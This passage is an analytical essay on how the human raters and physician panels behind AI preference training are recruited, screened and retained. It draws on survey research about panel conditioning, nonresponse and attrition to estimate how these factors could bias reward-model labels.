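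OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the raters who trained it. It hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their labels in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the training raters did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, against 73%). OpenAI also split the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they were trained on.

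This is decent evidence against the worry that InstructGPT had learned the quirks of 40 individuals. It is much weaker evidence about selection, because both groups came through the same two vendors. If people who look for work on Upwork judge answers differently from people who use chatbots, both groups would share that difference and the check would not detect it. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline. The training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time, and two groups can share a preference that strong while disagreeing about the two clonidine answers.

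The demographic figures come from a voluntary survey that 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered. Ten of the 19, or 52.6%, described themselves as Southeast Asian. Because the other 21 or so did not reply, the share on the whole team could be anywhere from about 25% to 78%. Such figures tend to lose their caveats when others repeat them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes the labellers as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), but the 53% refers to ethnicity and the 17% to nationality, not to where the labellers lived.

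Ouyang and colleagues report only enough to estimate the average number of labels per person. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, and most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. If all 40 contractors shared the work evenly, each would have handled about 830 prompts and ranked between four and nine answers to each. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how uneven the real distribution was or how long people stayed. They report that the instructions changed during the project and that researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, either of which could have produced panel conditioning.

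The researchers wrote that the group was clearly not representative of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. They said they had kept it small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few people working full-time.

### Larger panels, shorter descriptions

OpenAI's next papers gave less detail. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes its labellers in a few lines as hourly contractors who were fluent in English and mostly native speakers. It adds that OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers each to check quality. A developer would need this kind of overlap to estimate the intraclass correlation among its raters, which nobody seems to have published. For GPT-4 and later work, *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared annotators.

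Limited reporting about labellers predates chatbots and is not unique to OpenAI. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined what machine-learning papers report about human labelling. Of 45 papers that had collected new labels, only seven gave any detail about how the labellers were trained, and about half gave too little information to tell what instructions the labellers had.

OpenAI has become more forthcoming about its physicians, though mostly about how many there are. HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical answers, drew on 262 physicians. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, in a statement quoted by David Stephen in Irish Tech News. Over the previous few months, more than 170 of them had helped with research on mental-health conversations by doing at least one of the following: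 writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety, or giving general advice. That figure would include both a psychiatrist who joined one advisory call and one who rated a thousand responses.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that more than 260 physicians, across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties, had reviewed over 700,000 model responses. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. The physician network was evidently still running in August, when OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026) profiled the paediatrician who leads it.

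The number of countries, sixty, doesn't show how the physicians are distributed among them. A network of 201 Americans and one physician from each of 59 other countries would fit the description, and so would a network with four or five physicians from each country. The difference matters for the clonidine question because how quickly the father can see a doctor, and what it costs him, varies greatly between health systems.

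Headcounts also don't show turnover. The figures of 262, nearly 300 and more than 260 describe slightly different groups, since the second includes psychologists. Even for the same group, a steady total could mean that nobody had left or that half the members had left and OpenAI had replaced them.

If the same 260 people did all 700,000 reviews, each did about 2,700 on average. Using the intraclass correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, those reviews would carry about as much information about the profession's average taste as 2,600 independent judgments, far more than a panel of 40 could provide. Turnover would raise that number because more people would have contributed. But in its June account, OpenAI does not explain how it found these physicians, how many it approached, or what it asked of them before letting them in.

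In its October announcement, OpenAI wrote that it uses the network to inform its safety research and to "represent global views". This is a vague claim about a target population, but it goes further than developers usually do. It could mean the views of the world's clinicians or of the world's users, and nearly 300 clinicians are much better placed to speak for the first group. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI is presenting the clinicians as evidence of what a community believes, so how it chose them matters more than it would for a claim about medical accuracy.

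Physicians also judged the finished model. OpenAI had some of them answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared their answers with the models'. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'. OpenAI does not say whether it recruited the judges through the same channels as the physicians whose criteria had shaped the model. If it did, any preference peculiar to that network would have raised the model's score in the test as well as in training, much as a shared vendor could have inflated InstructGPT's ratings.

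### Who hears of the work and applies

Many developers recruit specialists through intermediaries. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), Tara Milutis names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as firms that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor has received the most press coverage. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), it places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

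There is less independent reporting on these firms than a search suggests, because one article appears under several titles. Josh Dzieza's March 2026 article for The Verge and New York Magazine has two English titles. AInauten's *You Could Be Next* reproduces the opening under one, and Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a link-blog entry, quotes it under the other. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) is a Chinese translation published in October. Its figure of about 30,000 professionals working through Mercor each week is therefore the company's own claim from the spring, not a new count.

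Dzieza's main subject, whom he calls Katya, was a freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost that work to AI. She followed a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting at $45 an hour and up, to a Mercor page that asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI. She closed the tab because it looked like a scam. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she got a message inviting her to apply, and she did.

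Her first reaction is a small example of selection. A marketer with a secure job who saw the same post and had the same suspicion would have less reason to come back, because an hourly fee appeals most to people who have no better use for their time. Milutis lists the kinds of people who do come back: professionals dealing with layoffs, underemployed writers and creatives, full-time workers adding a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees facing a bad job market. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes an automotive journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles.

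It is unclear how far this applies to physicians. The accounts describe in detail only a marketer, a journalist and a video editor, all from trades where work has been scarce. None of the accounts gives the share of a panel that is unemployed, and a physician can hold a part-time contract alongside a hospital job, so moonlighting may be more typical in medicine. The reporters' samples are selected too. Most of the workers in Dzieza's article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and people with a grievance may be more willing to take that risk than people who enjoy the extra income.

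### Who gets through the screening

Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, describes Mercor's interview as a 20-minute video call with an AI voice agent. The agent reads the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions to assess technical depth, reasoning, communication and knowledge of the field. Some roles add a written exercise that asks candidates to analyse model answers with a rubric. Katya found that the agent asked specific questions about her career. The interview was followed by a contract, a background check and software to monitor her computer, and some candidates will drop out at each of these steps.

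Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, so passing depends partly on how much they want the work. Suppose a borderline candidate has a 30% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Her chance of getting in is 30% if she stops after one failure and 76% if she is willing to use all four attempts.

Mercor also reuses assessment results for other suitable roles, so a physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning need not requalify for the next project. This is convenient and keeps costs down, but it means that a quirk in one test can affect panels for several clients. Developers who think they are buying separate opinions from the same firm may be getting the same people, or at least people approved by the same interviewer.

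### Who stays, and who does most of the work

Katya joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours. Managers referred only to "the client" and nobody told her whose model the work was for, so she could hardly have known whose judgment she was supposed to represent. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

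The next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after signing. The work was to grade conversations, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Almost Social quotes a passage in which other workers on a chat channel ask how long a batch of evening tasks will last, so they know whether they can go to bed. When no manager replies, they trade advice on staying awake.

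Schedules like this select for people who are free at short notice, and they probably also concentrate the labels among fewer members. None of the companies publishes the distribution. If 5 members of a 40-person panel produce half the labels and the other 35 share the rest equally, the panel is only as informative about the profession's average taste as 17.5 members who contribute equally. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, its labels can be equivalent to at most 175 independent judgments, compared with 400 if all 40 members contributed equally.

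Large projects can end as abruptly as Katya's first one. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Mercor had shut down Musen, a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, after telling some of them it would run until the end of the year. The report said Mercor then offered the workers a similar project at lower pay. Mercor called the information inaccurate but declined to say which details it objected to. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* and Futurism's *Short Changed* are both based on the Business Insider report.

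Members of survey panels mostly leave by choice, but here the client ended the project for everyone at once, so the ending itself had no selection effect. Selection occurs at the second offer, because a lawyer who has found a job will turn down the lower rate and one who hasn't may take it. If this happens a few times, the panel could increasingly consist of people who depend on the income, the same pressure that produces professional respondents in surveys.

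Short projects may not limit panel conditioning. In an extract that Longreads reprints, Dzieza argues that any one gig lasts only until the machines can imitate the skill. But someone who spends three weeks on each of ten projects has still spent more than half a year grading chatbots, and no single client would see that total. The video editor, the only worker whose tenure these reports give, told the Journal she had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months.

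### What the published records leave out

| Missing figure | Nearest figure in these documents | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| People invited, and people who refused | InstructGPT's "initial pool", size not given | Limits on how far the absent could change a result |
| Pass rates in screening | InstructGPT's soft cut-offs | An estimate of how selective each test is |
| Labels per person | Averages of about 830 prompts (InstructGPT) and 2,700 reviews (OpenAI's physicians) | An effective sample size |
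| Tenure | One video editor's six months | A comparison of new and long-serving raters |
| Dropout | More than 170 clinicians active, out of nearly 300 | A check on whether those who leave had judged differently |

Each of these would be useful, and data firms must hold most of them already, if only to pay people. But a complete record of who is on a panel still wouldn't reveal whether its judgments are biased. Take the trait that reporters mention most, being out of regular work. Let $s$ be the share of people without a regular job, and let $a$ be the share of a group who prefer answer A. Then

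$$\text{bias} = (s_{\text{panel}} - s_{\text{profession}}) \times (a_{\text{jobless}} - a_{\text{employed}}) + \text{selection within each group}$$

where both values of $a$ refer to the whole profession. If 40% of a physician panel lacked regular work, compared with 5% of all physicians, the first bracket would be 35 points. If 70% of jobless physicians preferred A and 50% of employed ones did, the second would be 20 points, and the first term would push the panel 7 points towards A. If the two groups judged alike, that term would be zero, however strange the panel looked on paper.

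Disclosures and reporting can at best fill in the first bracket. They provide no information about the second bracket or the last term, which covers the possibility that employed physicians who moonlight are, for example, more cautious than those who don't.

Developers already hold judgments from some people who never joined their panels. OpenAI had candidates for the InstructGPT panel rank model answers during screening, including candidates it then rejected. A developer that screens physicians in a similar way could compare the screening answers of those it accepted with those it rejected, and directly measure how much its screening shifted the panel's opinions. It would learn nothing about physicians who never applied, but it would not have to recruit anyone new.

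## Survey evidence on the effects of being asked repeatedly

Data firms don't publish how long their experts serve, and much of what is known about the effects of long service therefore comes from ordinary surveys. Survey researchers call these effects panel conditioning and disagree about how serious they are. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argued that social scientists ought to worry more about it. Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Panel Conditioning*, a brief from the research organisation NORC, call it "not a major, nor even minor, concern" in panels that serve many clients. Evidence supports both positions, partly because some panels change the subject from one survey to the next while others ask the same question every month.

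### How one answer can change the next

Answering a question can lead people to learn about its subject. Halpern-Manners (2013), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2012 article, suggests that respondents look up what they were unsure of or ask someone who knows. This can affect their next answer even if they have forgotten the survey. A physician who was unsure about clonidine when she judged her first pair of answers would probably read about it before judging another.

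People may also form an opinion because someone asked for it. A respondent without a settled view constructs one from whatever comes to mind. Next time she can more quickly recall that conclusion, and with repetition her opinion may become firmer, more consistent and more extreme. For example, few physicians have a view on whether a chatbot's answer should be four sentences or a page long, but after comparing fifty pairs of answers, a rater may well have a rule about it. Answers can also become more consistent without any change of conviction, since someone who remembers what she said last time may repeat it to avoid looking fickle.

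Respondents also learn how surveys work. Someone who discovers that having a job leads to twenty questions about it can say next time that she is out of work. She may also come to trust the interviewers and admit things she hid at first, or get bored and click through the questions. Embarrassment can change behaviour as well as answers. A person who has had to report heavy drinking might drink less, or might stop reporting it.

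Some of these processes change what a person thinks, and others change only what she reports. Let $b_s$ be her actual belief at her $s$-th survey and $e_s$ the error in how she reports it. If nothing outside the survey has changed her mind, panel conditioning is

$$C_s = (b_s - b_1) + (e_s - e_1)$$

Learning changes $b$. Trust should bring $e$ closer to zero, and fatigue should push it further away. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, point out that members whose beliefs have changed no longer resemble people who never joined, while members who have only become better at expressing their beliefs give answers that are a better guide to what everyone else thinks. A developer needs to know which has happened in order to decide whether to trust new or experienced raters when they disagree.

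### Panels that change the subject

Members of Pew Research Center's panel take about two surveys a month on varying subjects, and those who joined in 2014 had taken an average of 58 by October 2020. In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) tested the panel for conditioning in three ways, using the questions that Pew's staff thought were most vulnerable to it.

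In one experiment, Pew surveyed its whole panel about news and media in November 2019, then split the respondents at random into two groups. It asked 1,000 of them nothing more about the subject for 11 months and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August 2020 it asked both groups and a new cohort taking its first panel survey some of the original questions. If repeated questions had made people more interested in public affairs, the group invited to the extra surveys should have reported following public affairs more.

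Among established panel members, 50% of those Pew had asked often said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of those it had asked rarely. There was a similar gap in how closely they said they followed the news. The two established groups did not differ significantly in how often they discussed politics, but 24% of the new cohort said they did so nearly every day, compared with 18% of the established members Pew had asked rarely. There were no significant differences in party identification or voter registration.

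Amaya and colleagues think the most likely explanation is more accurate reporting. People tend to exaggerate admirable habits, and members who trust Pew may feel less need to. The researchers concede that tired or hurried respondents could produce the same pattern, but they doubt that members were trying to shorten the survey, because answers on this panel rarely affect how many questions follow.

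This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment gives it limited support. Pew assumed that a rise would indicate harm and a fall would probably indicate improvement, and it had no independent record of how closely anyone followed the news. Growing trust fits the answers about discussing politics well, because newcomers differed from established members. It fits the 57% and 50% less well, because both groups already belonged to the panel and differed in how often Pew had asked them about news. The repeated questions may have made people notice how little news they followed, which would also count as better reporting, or people may have grown tired of the subject.

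For its second test, Pew compared six cohorts recruited between 2014 and 2020 at four or five points in time. Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance: 29 of 35 comparisons for following government, 29 of 32 for following the news, 26 of 35 for discussing politics, and all 20 for party identification. The exception was voter registration, where the newest cohort consistently reported the lowest rate. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits said they were registered, compared with 79% of the 2015 and 2017 recruits and 82% of the 2014 recruits. Amaya and colleagues suggest that joining the panel reminds people to register.

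Attrition could also explain the registration gap. The analysis included only people still answering in August 2020, when only 2,188 of the 5,338 who joined in 2014 were active. People who keep answering surveys for six years may be more likely to register to vote anyway, and Pew's weights may not have removed that difference.

The third test avoided self-reports by using voter records from two commercial files, which cover elections before and after people joined the panel. In the 2014 election, 68% of the people who had already joined voted, compared with 62–64% of those who would join later. The gap had disappeared by 2016 and did not return in 2018, so it could have been a brief effect of joining, or chance. Voter records can show only changes in behaviour, so they cannot show whether reported news-following fell because people answered more honestly or because they grew tired of the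 survey.

NORC also found little effect of repeated surveying in its own AmeriSpeak panel. Bilgen and Dutwin describe a survey on subjects ranging from immigration to gun control, which NORC repeated almost a year later. Longer-serving members did not differ significantly from newer ones in political knowledge, such as which party held the Senate. The rates of "don't know" answers and of identical answers all the way down a grid changed little over the year. But a member's tenure measured her experience of surveys in general, not how often she had answered these particular questions. Bilgen and Dutwin advise caution when a survey repeats questions that test knowledge. Pew and NORC also have an interest in the result, since each was assessing a panel it depends on.

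The General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes that NORC also conducts, gives less reassuring results. In 2006 it began interviewing the same people up to three times, two years apart. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, used the overlap between successive panels to separate conditioning from attrition. According to the thesis, the design compares the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had started in 2006 with those of 1,581 people who were new in 2008. Everyone in the first group had returned for a second interview, so the second group included only newcomers who would return in 2010. Both groups therefore consisted of people willing to come back once, and the main difference between them was that the first group had already been interviewed two years earlier.

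Of 297 items, 35 (about 12%) differed between the groups at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about 15, so the excess is roughly 20 items, or 7%. Ten items remained significant after a correction for the number of tests that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Neither figure is a precise count of the affected questions, because tests of this size can miss small effects.

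Some of the differences were substantial. In the experienced group, 53.5% thought the level of public assistance for Black Americans was about right, compared with 43.6% of newcomers. Only 1.2% of experienced respondents refused to give information about their phone, compared with 7.9% of newcomers, which looks like increased trust. Experienced respondents also did better on scientific facts. 65.6% correctly answered a question about antibiotics and viruses, compared with 59.4% of newcomers, and their share of correct answers was four to five points higher on radioactivity, plate tectonics and electrons. None of the four science differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though it is suggestive that all four were in the direction expected from learning. Halpern-Manners found very little evidence that people gave false answers to shorten the interview, and many items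 on which theory predicted an effect showed none.

He also compared the two groups on 19 questions that neither had seen before, where prior participation should make little difference. The groups differed on only one at the 5% level. This is weak evidence that the new questions were unaffected. If they had been affected as often as the old ones, the groups would have differed on about two of the 19 on average, and on one or none about a third of the time.

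Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, pooled experiments and similar comparisons on sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or undeclared income. They screened 2,355 articles and found 19 usable reports, with 154 comparisons between experienced and new respondents. They expected experience to make people more candid about attitudes and less candid about behaviour, but both average effects were very small and not statistically significant. Effects were larger when the gaps between surveys were shorter, but not when respondents had done more previous interviews.

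An average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions, and a few of the studies found medium or strong effects each way. The studies also provided little evidence about frequency, because about half the comparisons involved people with only one previous interview and hardly any studies were designed to vary the number. A small experiment in Halpern-Manners's thesis supports the finding about gaps between surveys. Members of an internet panel answered randomly assigned questions, then took another survey a month or a year later. Conditioning was strongest when the surveys were close together and the questions concerned past events that people found hard to recall on the spot.

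### Panels that ask the same question every month

The largest effects come from surveys of inflation. Each month, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about 1,300 American households how much they expect prices to rise, and each household can take part for up to twelve months in a row. Kim and Binder found that people's forecasts for the coming year fell by 1.2 percentage points after a single survey and were 2.6 points lower by the twelfth. Their uncertainty fell by 34%. To keep attrition from distorting the results, the main analysis included only people who completed all twelve surveys, but other samples gave similar figures.

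The change was large enough for Kim and Binder to conclude that repeat participants no longer represent the general population. *What's Happening with Inflation Expectations* (2025) recommends discarding all responses after a respondent's first survey. Only about 150 of the 1,300 households are new each month, so the published average mostly reflects repeat respondents. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new respondents expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while repeat respondents expected 2.4%. The overall average was 3.6%.

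Kim and Binder think people learned about inflation, presumably because being asked about it made them pay more attention to it. Most people overestimate inflation, which would explain why their forecasts fell as they learned. The forecasts also became more accurate. The effect was largest among people who had been most uncertain at first, and smaller among those with more education or higher incomes. People's expectations about their own earnings changed much less, probably because they already knew a lot about their earnings.

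Better reporting could explain part of the fall. Suppose people's beliefs stay fixed, but each person reports her belief plus a positive error that follows a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. If the logarithm of the error has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. As people get better at answering and $\sigma$ falls from 1.5 to 1, the average error falls from 3.1 to 1.6 points. Measured expected inflation would drop by 1.4 points although nobody had learned anything. Kim and Binder consider learning more likely, because the gap between new and experienced respondents varied with economic events, but they can't rule out better reporting.

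European data suggest that fatigue contributes too. Gautier and Montornès (2025), in *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, analysed more than 950,000 responses from about 105,000 people in a European Central Bank survey. After a year, expected inflation was about 2 percentage points lower than at the first survey. Forecast errors shrank by only about half as much, so part of the fall made forecasts lower without making them more accurate, which learning alone would not explain. With experience, people also became more likely to say that prices would not change, and they spread their probabilities over fewer outcomes. Both kinds of answer are quick to give, which is consistent with fatigue, though narrower probabilities could also reflect real confidence.

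Gautier and Montornès found almost no effect among households that were already attentive to inflation, and a fall of about 3 points within six months among the rest. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because they classified people by how close their first estimate of current inflation was to the true rate. Anyone who gives an extreme figure once is likely to give a more ordinary one next time, even without learning anything, so part of the improvement among inattentive households would have happened anyway. Kim and Binder's comparisons by education and income are less exposed to this problem and show a similar pattern.

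Experience with the survey also changed how people reacted to events. When oil prices halved in 2014, new respondents' inflation forecasts responded about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced respondents. The designers of the New York survey had argued that a steady mix of new and old members would keep any conditioning constant, so month-to-month changes would still be reliable. Kim and Binder's result undermines this argument, because a steady mix doesn't keep the bias constant if experienced members react differently to news.

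The relationship between answers also changed, with planned spending depending more strongly on expected inflation among more experienced members. The equivalent in preference data would be a change in how strongly an answer's length or caution affects a physician's choice, which is the kind of relationship a reward model learns. A developer could therefore see the same overall share of cautious choices from month to month while the model learned different reasons for them.

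### People who have done the experiment before

A laboratory task is closer to AI labelling than an opinion survey is, because participants respond to material the researcher has designed. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci, Peer and colleagues (2015) had people complete the same 12 experimental tasks twice, first as part of Many Labs, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, and again a few days, a week or a month later. The differences between experimental conditions were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people the researchers had moved to a different condition.

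A standard framing experiment illustrates why moving participants from one version to another might matter. The researcher tells half the participants that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients and the other half that 400 of the 600 will die. The outcomes are identical, but the wording affects how attractive people find the treatment. Someone who has already seen one version may notice that the other is equivalent and correct for the wording. Memory should matter much less in tasks where knowing the purpose doesn't help, such as pressing a key as fast as possible when a shape appears.

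Whether experienced participants are more useful depends on what the researcher wants to know. They may judge a treatment more carefully, but they are a worse guide to how a patient will react on hearing the news for the first time. A physician who has read 400 emergency warnings may no longer be startled by another, while a daughter asking about her dizzy father will be frightened and read it only once. The physician can still check the warning's accuracy, but her reaction may no longer show whether it would cause panic.

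The Association for Psychological Science's summary *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* passes on the researchers' advice to track people's participation history where possible and to consider new materials. A data firm could easily track participation within its own projects, but not across its competitors'.

### What carries over to AI raters

AI raters do much more of one thing, at much shorter intervals, than the members of any of these panels.

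| Group | Earlier exposure | Gap between rounds | Difference from less experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | One interview | Two years | About 12% of items at the 5% level |
| University of Michigan consumer survey | One interview | Six months | Expected inflation 0.3 points lower |
| Pew experiment | Invitations to six extra surveys on the subject | Seven surveys within nine months or so | 7 points fewer following public affairs |
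| New York Fed survey | Eleven surveys | One month | Expected inflation 2.6 points lower |
| OpenAI's physicians | About 2,700 reviews each, on average | Perhaps minutes | Unpublished |

Kim and Binder, who report the Michigan figure, attribute its small size to the longer gap between interviews. Their result and Burgard and colleagues' finding suggest that labelling, where the next pair may follow within minutes, is more likely to produce conditioning than an occasional survey.

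Almost half of the fall in American inflation forecasts came after the first survey, and in the European data the effect levelled off after about a year. We therefore can't assume that 2,700 reviews have hundreds of times the effect of eleven surveys. If raters follow a similar pattern, much of the change could take place in their first days on a project, and replacing them after six months would do little to prevent it.

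The findings of little or no change are the hardest to transfer to AI feedback panels. Pew and NORC vary their subjects, so someone who answers questions about religion this week and immigration in two weeks has little opportunity to develop a routine for either. Attachment to a political party is also an old and stable part of most people's identity, unlike a preference between two chatbot answers. Burgard and colleagues' result concerns embarrassing questions, and stating such a preference isn't embarrassing. The trust that may have made Pew's respondents more honest has no obvious counterpart among raters, since they aren't revealing anything about their own lives.

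Pew's experiment is more relevant than its other two tests because it varied how often people were asked about the same subject. Suppose six extra rounds moved an evenly split clonidine panel by the same 7 points, to 57% in favour of A. With the training settings used earlier ($\beta = 0.5$ and equal starting odds), the tuned model would give A 64% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that physicians would move that far, or in that direction, but a shift that a pollster can accept might still matter to a developer because tuning can amplify it.

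Pew also had good reason to doubt that people were changing their answers to shorten its survey, because their answers rarely made it longer. Labelling software can easily give people a reason to do this. If a physician must write a paragraph whenever she marks an answer unsafe or chooses "strongly prefer", she will soon learn which choices let her avoid the writing. The General Social Survey found little sign of such behaviour, but its respondents took the same long interview only once every two years.

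Experts already know their subject, which is the best argument against expecting large effects in expert panels. Kim and Binder found that business executives, whose forecasts were more accurate to begin with, lowered them by only 0.2 to 0.33 points after six months, compared with 2.2 points for households. The executives also had longer gaps between surveys, so knowledge may not be the whole explanation. In *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, Clements (2021) studied professional economic forecasters and found that newcomers' probability forecasts for inflation were less accurate than those of regular members, as one would expect if newcomers were still learning. But the two groups differed in fewer ways once he allowed for lasting differences between individual forecasters, so some of what looked like inexperience may have reflected who the newcomers were.

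On this evidence, repeated questioning should barely change a physician's view that stopping clonidine suddenly is dangerous. She understood this before anyone asked, as a household knows its own income. Her views on how long an answer should be, how strongly a chatbot should word a warning, or when it should send a stranger to hospital are more like a household's view of inflation. She has probably given them little thought, and her experience of treating patients in person helps only partly. Conditioning is therefore most likely in the judgments of taste and risk that decide which of two responses she prefers, where a developer has no correct answer that would reveal it.

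The people who run these surveys avoid correcting members' opinions. Households learned about inflation from the news and from shopping, and their forecasts moved partly towards the true figure. A rater learns from the developer's guidelines and from reviewers who question her choices, so her labels will tend to move towards whatever the developer already believes. That suits a developer who uses raters as an extension of itself, in Coyne's sense, but not one who wants to use their labels as evidence. The survey data can't show how large this effect is. The most direct way to measure it is to have the same raters judge the same answers again.

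## Studies of refusal, dropout and professional survey takers

Repeated questioning can change only the people who keep answering. Most of the people a pollster invites never start, and many who start soon stop. Survey researchers have tried for decades to work out how the missing people would have answered. They have also studied people who take so many paid surveys that it is close to a job.

### Low response and bias

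Suppose that everyone a researcher invites either answers or doesn't, and let $R$ be the share who answer. The selection formula then reduces to

$$\text{bias} = (1 - R) \times (\bar{y}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{y}_{\text{didn't}})$$

The developer in the clonidine example wrote to 2,000 physicians and signed up 300, a response rate of 15%. If 60% of the 300 prefer answer A and so do 60% of the other 1,700, the bias is zero. If only 50% of the others prefer A, the bias is 8.5 points.

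Seeking more responses reduces the first factor but can increase the second. Suppose the developer sends a reminder that stresses patient safety, and 300 more physicians respond, 70% of whom prefer A. The response rate has doubled to 30%, but the bias has grown to 13.5 points.

Groves and Peytcheva (2008) compiled 59 studies of nonresponse and, according to the National Academies, found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. If the two had risen together, survey organisations could have reduced bias by putting more effort and money into getting people to respond.

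Response rates still matter, though some people concluded that they don't. The blog *response rates and responsive design* (2017) argues against that conclusion and quotes a later paper that calls response rates poor predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant". A high rate at least limits how wrong a survey can be. If 15% of physicians answer and 60% of those who answer prefer A, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. If 92% answer and the split is the same, the true share must be between 55% and 63%.

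### How a panel's losses multiply

Of the 5,602 panel members Pew invited to take its August 2026 survey, 5,166 answered, a response rate of 92%. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) also reports the earlier losses. Only 12% of the people Pew tried to recruit answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited onto the panel, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of those who agreed were still active in August.

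$$0.12 \times 0.74 \times 0.40 \times 0.92 \approx 0.033$$

Of every 1,000 people at the start, about 33 answered. If every active member had taken part, the number would have been 36, so the last step accounts for little of the total loss. The biggest loss came at first contact, before anyone had seen an ordinary panel survey.

Small differences in willingness also multiply. If supporters of answer A were 10% more likely than supporters of B to get through each of four such steps, they would be 46% more likely to end up in the data ($1.1^4 \approx 1.46$). An evenly divided profession would then appear 59% in favour of A, even though the difference at each step might not seem alarming. The share of experts who completed a task, if a developer reports it, is the equivalent of Pew's 92%.

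Checking whether the remaining 3% still resemble the country requires outside figures. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) reviewed 44 studies from 12 countries that compared such panels with official statistics or traditional surveys. It measured relative bias, which is the gap between the panel's figure and the benchmark, divided by the benchmark. If 20% of people smoke and a panel estimates 22%, the relative bias is 10%.

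Across 1,897 estimates the pooled relative bias was 23%, but the median was 12%, because a minority of very bad estimates pulled the average up. Without the worst 5% of estimates, the pooled bias fell to 19%. Relative bias was 42% for highly sensitive subjects such as drug use, racism and voting, compared with 22% for subjects that were not sensitive.

About 94% of the variation was between estimates within the same study. The same panel, with the same history of refusals, could be accurate on one question and far off on another. This fits Groves and Peytcheva's result well, since a survey has a single response rate but its bias can differ from question to question.

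The 23% overstates the effect of refusal for three reasons. Relative bias magnifies errors about rare things, so a panel that estimates a 1% habit at 2% has a relative bias of 100%. Ivanovska and colleagues also ignored whether each error was too high or too low, so chance errors can't cancel out. An unbiased random sample of 1,000 people would miss a 5% characteristic by about 11% of its value on average. And people who have tried cocaine may join a panel as readily as anyone else and then deny having tried it. Even so, for an evenly split question like the clonidine pair, the median relative bias of 12% would be an error of 6 percentage points.

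### Physicians who don't answer

A developer could draw physicians at random from a licensing register but would still have to persuade them to answer. In *The impact of survey mode on the response rate in a survey*, Weaver, Beebe and Rockwood (2019) asked physicians drawn from the Minnesota medical board's list how they tell patients about medical errors, and 18.6% answered. Other physician surveys had higher response rates. In *Non-response in a survey of physicians*, Kühne, Behmann and colleagues (2011) received answers from 40% of 4,727 German physicians, and the rate varied by specialty and location.

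A Dutch survey, *The use of opioids at the end of life*, provides rare direct evidence about refusers. Of 989 physicians, 41% completed the questionnaire, and 78 of the rest returned a short form instead. Fewer of those 78 had prescribed opioids in the past year (85%, against 99% of the full respondents) or had experience of end-of-life care (84% against 97%), and more worked full time (80% against 55%). Specialty may explain part of the gap, since hospital specialists filled in 55% of the short forms but only 28% of the full questionnaires. The 78 are also only about an eighth of the physicians who didn't complete the questionnaire, and may be the most cooperative of them.

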